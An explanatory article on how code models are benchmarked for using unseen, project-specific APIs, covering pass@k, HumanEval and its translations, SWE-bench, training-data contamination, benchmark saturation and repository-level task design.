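# Evaluating Code Models on Unseen, Project-Specific APIs

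## What a project-specific API is and how code models are tested

An application programming interface, or API, is the set of functions, methods and classes in a piece of software that other software may use. A programmer can call them without reading how they work inside. Python's standard library is a well-known public API, and the internet has many examples of correct calls to it. A project-specific API is a function, method or class that one project defines for its own code to call. Most projects have them. For example, a company's billing system might have a function that charges a customer, which the rest of the company's code calls.

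Language models that write code learn mostly from public code. Their training data includes thousands of calls to the standard library but, unless private code has leaked, none to a company's internal billing function. Much of professional programming consists of calls to internal functions like this, so a model's usefulness at work depends partly on how well it uses an API that wasn't in its training data. The best-known tests of code models barely measure this, because their tasks are to write short, standalone functions.

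### The hotel-booking example

Nashid, Alian and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual API Completion for Unseen Repositories Using LLMs*, illustrate the difficulty with a small hotel-booking program. The program lives in a repository, which is a project's collection of code and other files together with the revision history of each. Its main file handles bookings and guest reviews and borrows functions from other files. In Python each such file is a module, and an import statement makes one module's definitions usable in another. Here is the main file, cut down to the lines that matter, with two calls that GitHub Copilot (a coding assistant that runs on a language model) wrote:

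```python
# hotel_management_system.py
import text_processing as tp
import payment_processing as pp
...
sentiment = tp.analyze(review_text)   # written by Copilot
...
pp.process_payment(payment)           # written by Copilot
```

Both calls are wrong, and the reason lies in two other files:

```python
# text_processing.py
def sentiment_analysis(text: str) -> str: ...

# payment_processing.py
def process_payment(name: str, payment: Payment) -> bool: ...
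```

(The paper actually labels the payment file `payment_processor.py`, which does not match the import. The slip makes no difference to the example.)

Each line that begins with `def` is a signature, which gives the function's name, its parameters in order, and, here, the types of the parameters and the result. The first signature shows that the project's function is named `sentiment_analysis`. No function called `analyze` exists, so Python would stop with an error at the call. The second signature shows that `process_payment` needs a name and a payment. Copilot passed only the payment, so Python would assign the payment object to the name parameter and then stop because the payment was missing.

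Both calls are still reasonable guesses. The first is inside a method called `analyze_sentiments`, the module processes text, and the argument is the text of a review, so many programmers would have called the function `analyze`. In the second, Copilot got the function's name right, and a function that processes payments clearly needs a payment. The guest's name was available as a variable, but nothing indicated that `process_payment` needed it. Both calls could run correctly in a different hotel program. Nashid and colleagues read a sample of outputs and found that most of Copilot's made sense for the task even where the call was wrong. For example, Copilot wrote `is_course_available` where the project had `is_course_active`.

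Nothing in the open file could have corrected either guess. The import line gives only the module's name and abbreviation, not its functions or their parameters, and the file contains no earlier call to either function that a model could copy. A careful programmer who had only this file would also be stuck, and would open `text_processing.py`. Code outside the file being edited that a programmer needs to write the right call is usually called cross-file context. In the hotel example, this context is two lines long.

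*CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a second case in which a model fails because it lacks information, not ability. A developer is writing a test for `CaseConverter`, a class defined in another file, and the test function's name mentions `convert_camel_to_snake`. CodeGen-2B-mono, a small code model, calls `convert_camel_to_snake`, but the method is actually named `camel_to_snake`. When the prompt includes the class from the other file, the same model writes the correct name.

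### Knowledge in the weights, in the prompt and in the files

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store whatever the model can recall without help. Researchers often call this parametric knowledge. It covers the standard library well but cannot include a function that was absent from the training data. The signature of such a function has to reach the model as text, either because a person or tool puts it in the prompt or because the model looks it up.

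Supplying the project's API signatures in the prompt helps a lot. Nashid and colleagues built a tool that looks up the imported module, collects its signatures and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt. On their Python completion tasks, GPT-4 named the right function 43.7% of the time when given only the open file and 81.5% of the time with the tool. Copilot was right 57.1% of the time with every project file in its workspace, but a model can use a file only if some of its text is in the prompt.

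Text in the prompt still differs from knowledge in the weights. It does not persist, so a model given a private library's documentation with each request starts from scratch every time, as *Learning from Execution* (2026) points out. A model may also have the documentation and call the API incorrectly. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) criticises earlier work for focusing mainly on whether the model sees the right API information and much less on whether it can then use it. The two sources of knowledge can conflict, too. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) deliberately creates such conflicts by giving models the specification of an updated API when their weights may hold the outdated usage. A wholly new API has no outdated version to interfere, but a general habit of naming such functions `analyze` might also mislead the model.

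A coding agent is a model that can search files, run commands and revise its work over many steps. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe the scaffold, the software around the model that provides its tools. One widely used scaffold, SWE-Agent, has a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, an editor that checks for errors and a command that searches a directory for a string. With tools like these, the hotel example becomes easy if the agent opens `text_processing.py` before writing the call, or runs the program and reads the error. The agent's success then depends on the scaffold and on the model's skill at both searching and coding.

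All of this assumes that the API is unseen, meaning that its name, signature and uses did not occur in the model's training data. An API can be project-specific without being unseen. The web framework Django has many internal functions that only its own code is meant to call, but its source has been public for years, so any large code model was probably trained on it. A public project can also be unseen if it was written after the model's training cutoff, the date after which the developers added nothing to the training data. The cutoff is hard to rely on because, as Nashid and colleagues complain, developers often do not disclose the exact date.

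Contamination occurs when a model is trained on the tasks, solutions or source code later used to test it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to showing students the problems and answers before an exam. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. For project-specific APIs, training on the source code alone is enough to make a test unreliable. A model trained on the hotel repository could write `tp.sentiment_analysis` from memory, so its success would not show how well it handles an unfamiliar project.

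### Testing by execution and pass@k

The older way to judge generated code is to compare its text with a reference solution, an answer written or checked by a person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex model and the HumanEval benchmark, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for running the code instead. Two programs can do exactly the same thing with hardly any text in common, and a textual comparison cannot allow for all the equivalent ways of writing a solution. Wrong programs from their model also often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a common measure of textual overlap. To test code by running it, a benchmark includes unit tests, short programs that call the generated code on chosen inputs and check the results. A sample counts as correct if it passes all of them. Because nobody had vetted the generated code, Chen and colleagues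 ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no harm.

Models usually produce code by random sampling, so the same prompt yields different programs on different attempts. The standard score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k samples passes all the tests. If a single sample passes with probability p, and the samples are independent, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k and

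pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In practice, p is unknown. One could generate k samples for each problem and record whether any passed, but this estimate is very noisy, though correct on average. Chen and colleagues therefore generate a larger number of samples, n (200 in their experiments, for k up to 100), count the c samples that pass, and calculate the probability that a random selection of k of the n samples would include at least one that passes.

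The formula follows by counting. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n, k) possible groups of k samples. A group contains no correct sample only if all its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) groups like that. The share of groups with at least one correct sample is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If there are fewer than k failures, C(n − c, k) is zero and the estimate is 1.

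This estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions equals the true pass@k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof. Any group of k samples consists of k independent draws from the model, so the chance that it contains a correct one is exactly pass@k. The formula averages the results for all such groups. These results have the same expected value, so their average has it too, even though the groups overlap and are not independent. The original proof by Chen and colleagues uses algebra to show that, because c follows a binomial distribution, the sum over its possible values simplifies to 1 − (1 − p)^k.

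If three of ten samples pass, the estimate for k = 1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share that passed. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five samples, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.917.

Substituting the observed pass rate of 0.3 for p gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 = 0.832, which is lower than the 0.917 from the counting formula. This shortcut amounts to drawing five samples from the ten with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn more than once, and on average the result is too low. For example, if p is 0.5 and n and k are both 2, the true pass@2 is 0.75. The two samples contain zero, one or two passes with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The counting formula gives 0, 1 and 1 in these cases, which averages 0.75, while the shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1, which averages 0.625. More samples shrink the gap, but Chen and colleagues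 found that it had not fully closed even with more than five times as many samples as k. The counting formula is unbiased, but with only ten samples, its estimate of 0.917 could still be well off the true value for that problem.

A benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its problems. The derivation requires n independent samples from the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) objects to the misuse of n as the number of test cases run on one submission, which is a single sample regardless of how many tests it faces.

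Pass@k scores also depend on the choice of k. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval's problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The higher figure is relevant when a user can run the tests on 100 candidates and keep one that works. Pass@1 is much closer to the situation of a programmer who accepts a single suggestion in an editor.

### The format of a SWE-bench task

Running code can also test changes to a whole project. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from the history of 12 popular Python repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a developer resolved with a pull request (a proposed set of changes), which the project merged. The model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch, which specifies the lines to change.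 The benchmark applies the patch and runs tests that the model never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, while the rest already passed and should still pass. The model gets credit only if every test passes. The developer's own patch, or "gold patch", is the reference solution, and the benchmark includes only tasks where it made at least one failing test pass. On average, gold patches change 33 lines in a codebase of 438,000 lines.

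Tasks like this routinely involve project-specific APIs, but models have usually seen those APIs before. Brand and Denain note that nearly half of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened by hand, comes from Django. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. That July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, many because their tests required details missing from the task description, and withdrew the recommendation.

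## What HumanEval and its translations leave unmeasured

SWE-bench tasks at least take place inside a project, but for several years the scores that companies quoted when they released a code model came from much smaller tests. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) note in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* that every major announcement of a strong code model in 2023 and 2024 reported results on HumanEval, the similar MBPP, or both. These are function-level benchmarks, in which the model writes one self-contained function per task. A model could get a perfect score on either without calling any function that it had to look up.

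### What a HumanEval task contains

HumanEval has 164 Python problems. Each has a signature, a docstring (the text under the signature that describes what the function should do), a reference solution and unit tests, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because they had trained Codex on a large part of GitHub, which already held solutions to most existing problem sets. For example, more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The problems cover language comprehension, algorithms and simple mathematics, and some are about as hard as an easy job interview question.

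Here is one of them, with a shortened docstring and a correct answer on the last line:

```python
def solution(lst):
    """Return the sum of the odd elements in even positions.

    solution([5, 8, 7, 1])       ==> 12
    solution([30, 13, 24, 321])  ==> 0
    """
    return sum(x for i, x in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 0 and x % 2 == 1)
```

The model receives everything above the last line. The 12-billion-parameter Codex had a 17% chance of passing the tests in a single attempt, so the problem was hard for its time. It is hard because the model must distinguish "odd elements" from "even positions", but everything needed to do that is in the prompt or in Python itself.

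Unlike the hotel program, the task has no import line, so the model does not have to find a function in another file. The input is a list of integers, so the model does not have to learn how a type like `Payment` works. The task also has no surrounding code, so there are no conventions to follow for naming, error handling or logging.

Of the three sample problems that Chen and colleagues print, the hardest comes closest to involving an API. Its prompt gives the full code of a function that scrambles a string, and the model must write one that unscrambles it. The scrambler rotates each group of three characters by one place, so running it twice more restores the original, and a model could solve the task by calling it. But because the prompt includes the scrambler's code, the model doesn't have to find the function or infer what it does from its name.

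MBPP is larger and easier than HumanEval, with 974 crowdsourced, entry-level Python problems and three tests for each. The original prompt includes the tests used to score the solution.

### The same tasks in other languages

*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) translated both benchmarks into 18 more programming languages, using a converter of about 200 lines for each. A converter translates the signature, the unit tests, the docstring and any types that the new language requires. It also adjusts the vocabulary, so that a Python "list" becomes a "vector" in C++. It doesn't translate function bodies, because the model has to write those.

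*Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (Athiwaratkun, Gouda et al., 2022) used the same approach for MBXP and Multilingual HumanEval, which cover more than ten languages. In one example, the Python function `binomial_coeff(n, k)` becomes the Java method `binomialCoeff(int n, int k)`, and a test that expects 10 for the inputs 5 and 2 becomes the equivalent Java test. For HumanEval-X, introduced in *CodeGeeX* (2023), researchers rewrote every prompt, solution and test by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, for a total of 820 problem-solution pairs including the Python originals.

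Automatic conversion works only because the tasks have no dependencies. As Cassano and colleagues point out, every HumanEval function takes and returns simple values, such as numbers, strings and lists of them, which a short converter can handle. The converters still have to drop five problems that use loose Python types such as `Any` when the target is a stricter language like C++ or Rust. A task that called `process_payment` would be much harder to convert. Converting it to Java would require a Java version of the payment module and of everything that module imports, and the converter would soon be porting the whole project.

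Translating the tasks therefore changes their syntax but not their dependency structure. In *The Fault in our Stars*, Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024) graded nine benchmarks by how much outside code the answers need. They put HumanEval and its multilingual version at the same level, where a language's standard library is enough.

The translations measure how well coding skill carries over between languages. This is somewhat relevant to unfamiliar APIs, because a model that knows little PHP also has to pick up names and rules from the prompt. Athiwaratkun and colleagues found that a few examples in the prompt reduced compilation and parsing errors in languages outside the main training data. But those languages were not entirely unseen, because snippets of one language often sit inside files of another, such as JavaScript inside a Python string. The researchers think this is how a model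 trained only on Python learned to write some JavaScript.

### How much real code depends on other code

The missing dependencies matter because most real functions, unlike `solution`, have them. *CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined the 100 most popular Python projects and the 100 most popular Java projects on GitHub. It found that more than 70% of the functions were non-standalone, meaning that they used something beyond the language's built-ins and standard library. *DevEval* (2024) gives a similar figure of 73.8% for 500 projects, while HumanEval has no such functions.

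The 70% figure includes functions that don't call a project-specific API from another file. CoderEval's count includes functions that need only a public package. DevEval's is closer to a count of project-specific dependencies, since it marks those within a class, within a file or across files, but it includes methods that only read a variable of their own class. CoderEval's tasks can be used to estimate the cross-file share roughly. Judging by the published pass rates, 23 of the 230 Python tasks and 44 of the 230 Java tasks need code from another file. However, developers chose these tasks by hand and kept only functions with fewer than ten outside names, so the share in ordinary code could be quite different.

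Yu and colleagues sorted the tasks by the most distant code each one needs. The table shows the share of single attempts that passed on the Python tasks for two models. The task counts are calculated from the published percentages. PanGu-Coder here has 300 million parameters, and ChatGPT is GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Most distant code needed | Tasks | ChatGPT | PanGu-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-ins only | 35 | 52.3% | 23.7% |
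| Standard library | 28 | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| Public package | 21 | 21.4% | 13.3% |
| Same class | 55 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| Same file | 68 | 21.0% | 9.4% |
| Another file | 23 | 9.6% | 6.1% |

ChatGPT passed 35.9% of the time on standalone functions and 15.5% on the rest. In Java the gap was wider, at 64.9% against 19.7%. Differences between neighbouring rows are less reliable, because some groups are small and the tasks differ in other ways. For example, ChatGPT did worse on functions that use the standard library than on those that use code in the same file, which is hard to explain by dependencies.

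A bigger problem with reading these scores as a measure of skill is that the prompts contained only a function's name, signature and docstring. ChatGPT never saw the class, the file or the project, so it had even less context than Copilot did in the hotel example. The low scores in the last rows show that a model cannot reliably guess names it has not been given. Yu and colleagues left the question of how well it would have used those names to later work.

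### Wrong answers that pass the tests

HumanEval also has faults as a test of standalone functions. The best documented is that its tests pass some incorrect code. One problem requires a function that returns the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's code sorted them correctly and then converted the result to a set, which has no guaranteed order, but it still passed every test.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, looked for such cases with a system called EvalPlus. It works in three steps:

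1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and proposes about 30 demanding inputs for each problem.
2. A program makes around 1,000 more by altering these according to their type, for instance by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.
3. The system runs the model's code and the reference solution on every input and compares the outputs.

For about half the problems, the researchers also wrote conditions for valid inputs, so a model would not lose credit for mishandling an input the task was never meant to cover.

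The average number of tests rose from 9.6 to 764 per problem. (The 9.6 is higher than the 7.7 that Chen and colleagues give, at least partly because Liu and colleagues count more than 100 random checks as separate tests in each of four problems.) GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests but overtook it on the new ones.

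The comparison also exposed 18 faulty reference solutions, 11% of the total. A date checker, for instance, rejected 31 December because of a missing pair of brackets, and none of the original tests covered that date.

A benchmark designer doesn't need to write 764 tests per task, though. Liu and colleagues cut the set to about 16 per problem, chosen largely because they caught other models' wrong answers. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on the small set, close to its 76.2% on the full one. A few tests aimed at mistakes models make are more useful than hundreds of easy ones, and this should hold equally for project-specific APIs.

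### Copies in the training data

Chen and colleagues wrote new problems for HumanEval to keep the solutions out of the training data, but this protection did not last. Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for the HumanEval prompts and found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. When they gave a commercial model only parts of some prompts, leaving the task ambiguous, it still produced the exact reference solution.

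Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public collections of training data, the Pile and the Stack. They compared each reference solution with every passage of the same length, then ran the 500 closest matches through a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names. For HumanEval, 12.2% of the solutions had a perfect match in the Pile and 18.9% in the Stack. For MBPP, the figures were 3.6% and 20.8%. The makers of the Stack had already tried to filter out both benchmarks by matching text.

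Some of these matches may not be copies of the benchmark. One MBPP solution checks whether all the numbers in a list are different by comparing the list's length with that of the corresponding set. The Stack contains a nearly identical function that does this for a graph. There are only so many sensible ways to write a short standalone function, and many are already on GitHub, so a hand-written problem may already have a solution there even if its wording is new.

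When Riddell and colleagues removed the HumanEval problems with perfect matches, all three models they tested scored lower. StarCoderBase fell from 30.5% to 22.6%, CodeGen-NL from 14.6% to 8.3% and Pythia from 9.8% to 4.2%. Part of the drop could be because widely copied problems are easier. Their results on MBPP suggest this is not the full explanation, since StarCoderBase did better on the problems in its own training data, while the other two models generally did worse on those same problems.

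The order of the three models stayed the same, but Matton and colleagues found that rankings changed when they tested 28 models on both HumanEval and LBPP, a set of 161 new problems they commissioned in HumanEval's style. Mistral Large dropped from first place to fifth, and Claude 3 Haiku from eighth to fourteenth.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Riddell and colleagues compared three models with widely separated scores, using the same problems with some removed. The LBPP problems are new but also harder, because the annotators kept only those that a strong in-house model failed. A change in rank might therefore reflect difficulty as much as leakage. Many of the shifts are also small. With 161 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, and Claude 3 Haiku, in fourteenth place, was only 6 points behind eighth. Mistral Large is stronger evidence of a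 real change in rank, since it led GPT-4o by 2 points on HumanEval and trailed it by 13 on LBPP.

The most direct evidence of distortion comes from an experiment by Matton and colleagues, who added a popular set of model-written exercises to one model's training data. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9%, while its LBPP score did not change. Such leakage can easily change the ranking of models with similar scores, but it probably can't make a weak model look like one of the best, since scores on the two tests still correlated strongly across the 28 models.

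### Scores near the ceiling

By 2024 the best models in that comparison had passed 90% on HumanEval. Silva and Perera (2026), in *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, mention in passing that current models exceed 90% on both HumanEval and MBPP with a single attempt. A model that scores 96% fails six or seven HumanEval problems, and some of those failures may be due to errors in the benchmark, which has 18 faulty reference solutions.

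Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when statistics can no longer separate the top models and their scores are close to the highest anyone has reached. HumanEval is their first example. To measure saturation, they take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divide it by the standard error of that gap. Calling the result R, the saturation index is

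exp(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the researchers class as high or very high.

The index depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark with n tasks as if it had only √n, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 96% on a test of HumanEval's size and the fifth scores 92%. With √164 ≈ 12.8 tasks, the standard error of the gap is 9.4 points and the index is 0.83, or high. With all 164 tasks, the standard error is 2.6 points and the index is 0.10, or low. The ranking of benchmarks is more trustworthy than the labels, because when the study made this change, the order remained much the same but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category.

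Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks with more tasks tended to be less saturated. They found no clear difference from keeping the tests private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private tests. A new benchmark with 164 tasks, the size of HumanEval, would probably be too small.

Models have reached a ceiling on HumanEval, but not on standalone programming problems in general. Silva and Perera gave two small models contest problems published after March 2025, with reasoning set to minimal. GPT-5 mini solved 40.8% and Gemini 3 Flash solved 60.4%. Harder problems can separate models' scores again for a while, but they still don't test how well models use unfamiliar APIs.

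### What ClassEval and BigCodeBench add

Some later benchmarks do include dependencies. Each ClassEval task requires the model to write a whole Python class, whose methods may call one another and share data. This tests whether a model can keep a larger piece of code consistent. According to *DevEval*, however, all the dependencies are inside the class, so the model never has to look outside it for a definition.

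BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python tasks that require calls to a wide range of library functions. It is a much better test than HumanEval of whether a model can choose an API, pass the right arguments and combine several calls. But the libraries are public, so a high score may depend heavily on what the model memorized in training.

### Functions, files and repositories from the same projects

HumanEval and SWE-bench differ in project context and in almost everything else, so comparing scores on the two is a poor way to measure the effect of context. In *PolyCodeEval*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by taking tasks of several sizes from the same 58 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and C++. For a function task, they removed one function's body from a project, gave the model a description and the signature, inserted its answer into the project and ran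 the relevant tests. File tasks work the same way, with an average of 898 lines to write. In the repository tasks, a coding agent builds the whole project, either from a description alone or with a skeleton of the original's files and interfaces.

The table shows the share of tasks on which the code compiled and passed every test. "Model alone" means the model received only the task prompt and could not explore the project.

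| Task | Number | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 2,324 | 48.8% | 40.4% | 71.7% (RepoCoder, GPT-5.4) |
| File | 150 | 55.3% | 57.3% | 76.7% (Codex, GPT-5.4) |
| Repository from a description | 58 | – | – | 22.4% (Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6) |
| Repository from a skeleton | 58 | – | – | 31.0% (Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6) |

RepoCoder searches the project for relevant code, has the model write a draft, and then uses the draft to search again. Codex here is OpenAI's coding agent, not the 2021 model of the same name, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

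Each function task asks for a single function, as HumanEval's do, but these functions average 29 lines, compared with the 7.8 that Yu and colleagues report for HumanEval. GPT-5.4 alone solved fewer than half of them. The C++ results suggest why. Only 56.0% of the model's C++ functions compiled inside their projects, but those that did passed 99.2% of their tests on average. Most of the failures came from code that did not fit the project, and faulty logic was much rarer. With RepoCoder, 81.7% compiled and 78.5% passed all their tests. HumanEval does not test whether code fits a project because its functions don't belong to one. In Python, more of the functions ran and then failed tests, perhaps because Python reports a wrong name only when it runs the line containing it.

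Models scored higher on file tasks than on function tasks, even though the file tasks were some 30 times longer. Yang and colleagues compared results on 1,891 functions that the models had written both individually and as part of a whole file. GPT-5.4 got 50.1% right individually and 55.0% as part of the file, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 40.2% to 51.6%. The extra information about the rest of the file apparently outweighed the extra work.

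Project structure can also make it harder to write code that compiles. When Claude Code was given a skeleton to fill in instead of only a description, it completed more repositories correctly, but the share that compiled fell from 74.1% to 62.1% because its code had to match interfaces someone else had designed.

The projects are public, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have trained on them, so these scores may overstate performance on unseen code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the task descriptions and many of the additional tests, which could bias a comparison that includes it. Neither problem casts much doubt on the C++ result, because it compares a single model with and without access to the project.

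### What a function-level score predicts

Few studies have tested the same models on HumanEval and on tasks with project dependencies. CoderEval did, and HumanEval scores were a poor guide to the results on its own tasks. With ten attempts per problem, ChatGPT solved 73.0% of HumanEval, while CodeGen, a model with 350 million parameters, solved 22.8%. On CoderEval's Python tasks, they solved 30.0% and 23.5%, so ChatGPT's lead shrank from 50 points to less than 7. On the 167 non-standalone tasks, ChatGPT and PanGu-Coder each solved 39, though ChatGPT kept a clear lead on single attempts, at 15.5% to 8.9%.

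The missing context weakens this evidence. If the prompts omit names that all the models need, a stronger model has little chance to score higher, and the scores will bunch together. The gap might well have reopened if the prompts had included the relevant code. PolyCodeEval is more informative, although its smallest tasks are already inside projects and it has no HumanEval scores to compare. Without agents, GPT-5.4 led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 8 points on functions and trailed it by 2 on files. Their respective agents, Codex and Claude Code, finished one project apart on whole repositories. On files, Codex led by 20 points, partly because 20 of Claude Code's 150 runs crashed, timed out or left nothing to test for other reasons. On these larger tasks, the software around the model mattered at least as much as the model's skill at writing functions.

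Function-level scores can probably separate very weak models from strong ones on project work too, but they are probably almost useless for predicting which of two strong models will do better. The leading models all score above 90% on HumanEval, so the comparison between strong models is usually the one that matters.

Function-level tests are still useful, partly because they are cheap to run. Running GPT-5.4 alone on PolyCodeEval's functions cost about 2 cents per task, while running Claude Code on the skeleton repositories cost about $1.77 per repository. HumanEval also doesn't require anyone to install and maintain 58 projects. Function-level tests also still separate small models. On MBXP, Athiwaratkun and colleagues saw scores rise steadily as their models grew from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, so a developer training a model in that size range can learn a lot from an afternoon's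 run.

The greatest advantage of HumanEval and its translations is that each prompt contains everything the solution needs, so a failure cannot be due to a missing definition or a bad search. This makes them useful alongside a test on unseen APIs. If a model fails to call `process_payment` correctly and also fails to write HumanEval's `solution` function, the payment module may have contributed little to the first failure.

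## Defining the task and the code the model may see

HumanEval's prompts are self-contained and need no other context. Repository-level benchmarks set tasks inside a whole project, so their designers must decide which parts of the project the model may read before it starts, as well as how much code it will write. Benchmarks that look alike differ a good deal on both points, so their scores mean different things.

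### How much code the model writes

The smallest useful task is a single call. *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced RepoEval, a benchmark that includes 1,600 such tasks, 200 from each of eight Python repositories. In each task, the model reads unfinished code and completes a call to a function that the repository itself defines. In the hotel program, the prompt might end at `sentiment = tp.`, and the target call, the one the designer wants to elicit, would be `tp.sentiment_analysis(review_text)`. Because the model has little else to get wrong, this format is the best for testing whether it can use an unfamiliar API at all.

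The cursor position determines how much of the call the model has to write. If the prompt ends at `pp.process_payment(`, the model already has the function's name and only has to supply the arguments. Copilot guessed the name correctly but left out the guest argument, so this shorter task would still test the part it got wrong.

Some arguments make poor targets because they are a matter of judgement. Finkler, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, tested models on two large private codebases. In one example, a logging call's arguments include a severity level and a list of variables worth recording. A model they had tuned on the project gave usable values for all the required arguments, but chose a different severity level from the developer's and left out one variable. As they point out, models can't reliably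 predict choices like these unless the prompt spells them out. A designer should prefer calls whose arguments follow from the surrounding code.

The prompt can also be a request in words. A developer might type "charge the guest for the minibar", and the right answer would be `pp.process_payment(guest_name, minibar_payment)`. This tests whether a model can pick an API from a description, as a chat assistant must, but it is less like working in an editor. The developers who advised Finkler and colleagues did not want to write a prompt even half as long as the code they would get back.

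Completing a line is closer to what an editor's suggestions do. RepoEval also has 1,600 of these tasks, but Zhang and colleagues picked the lines at random, so a line may not contain a project-specific call. The format suits tests of fast suggestions. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes the completion models in JetBrains's code editors, where the goal is to answer 90% of requests within half a second. A model with that little time can't explore the project, so it is fair to test it on a single line with context a tool has chosen in advance.

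When the task is to write a whole function body, the model also has to recognize that an API is relevant. If the description of a `check_out` method mentions only that the guest pays the bill, a model could call the existing `process_payment` function or write new payment code. This makes the format suited to testing whether a model reuses a project's existing code. RepoEval has 373 function tasks of 3 to 30 lines, taken from six smaller repositories with unit tests. The drawback of this format is that a model can fail because of faulty logic even if it uses the API correctly.

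The largest tasks cover a whole repository. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a description of a project, with diagrams of its packages, classes and method signatures, and asks for all the code. The best model passed only 19.4% of the tests on average. But the model sees the signatures and writes most of the functions it calls, so this is a weak test of unfamiliar APIs. Changing an existing repository, as in SWE-bench, is a better test of them. This is the right format for testing whether a coding agent can do a developer's work, although a single pass or fail combines searching, calling APIs, editing and debugging.

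### Proving that the task needs another file

Whatever the format, a model may be able to finish the task from the open file alone. Some benchmarks are designed this way. For *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) made sure that a model could solve each of the 1,800 completion tasks from the code just before and after the gap, and their API category covers library functions. A test of project-specific APIs needs tasks that a model can't solve from the open file alone, and random sampling does not ensure this. Given only the open file, GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced the original code exactly on 34% to 41% of RepoEval's call and line tasks, but on only 4.9% of CrossCodeEval's Python tasks. The tasks differ in other ways, but much of the difference in scores probably comes from how Ding and colleagues selected the tasks for CrossCodeEval.

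They used static analysis, which examines code without running it. For a Python file, the method works like this:

1. Find every import from the same project.
2. Replace each one with an empty class of the same name.
3. Run Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, on the altered file. Keep only the errors that report a missing member, such as a method that the class does not have.
4. Find the same names in the original file. Their definitions must be in another file, because the checker could resolve them before the imports disappeared.
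5. Keep the first occurrence of each name. Put the cursor at a random point earlier on that line, and use the rest of the statement as the reference solution.

For Java, TypeScript and C#, the language's compiler takes Pylint's place. The result is about 10,000 tasks from 1,002 repositories.

Here is the method applied to the corrected hotel program:

```python
class tp: pass      # was: import text_processing as tp
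class pp: pass      # was: import payment_processing as pp
...
sentiment = tp.sentiment_analysis(review_text)   # error: no such member
...
pp.process_payment(guest_name, payment)          # error: no such member
```

Both calls qualify. But the Python version of the method would miss the second call if the file said `from payment_processing import process_payment`. The empty class would then be called `process_payment`, and a call to it would not produce a missing-member error. The model still couldn't tell from the open file that the function needs a guest's name, which is the detail Copilot got wrong. The analysis finds only hidden names, so a designer who cares about hidden parameters also has to look for direct calls to imported functions.

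Static analysis also can't show that a name is hard to guess. *DevEval* reports that GPT-4 produced about 17% of the project-specific names in the reference solutions when given a function's description and signature but none of the project's code. Developers name functions after what they do, so a model can often guess that a function for sending a request is called `send_request`.

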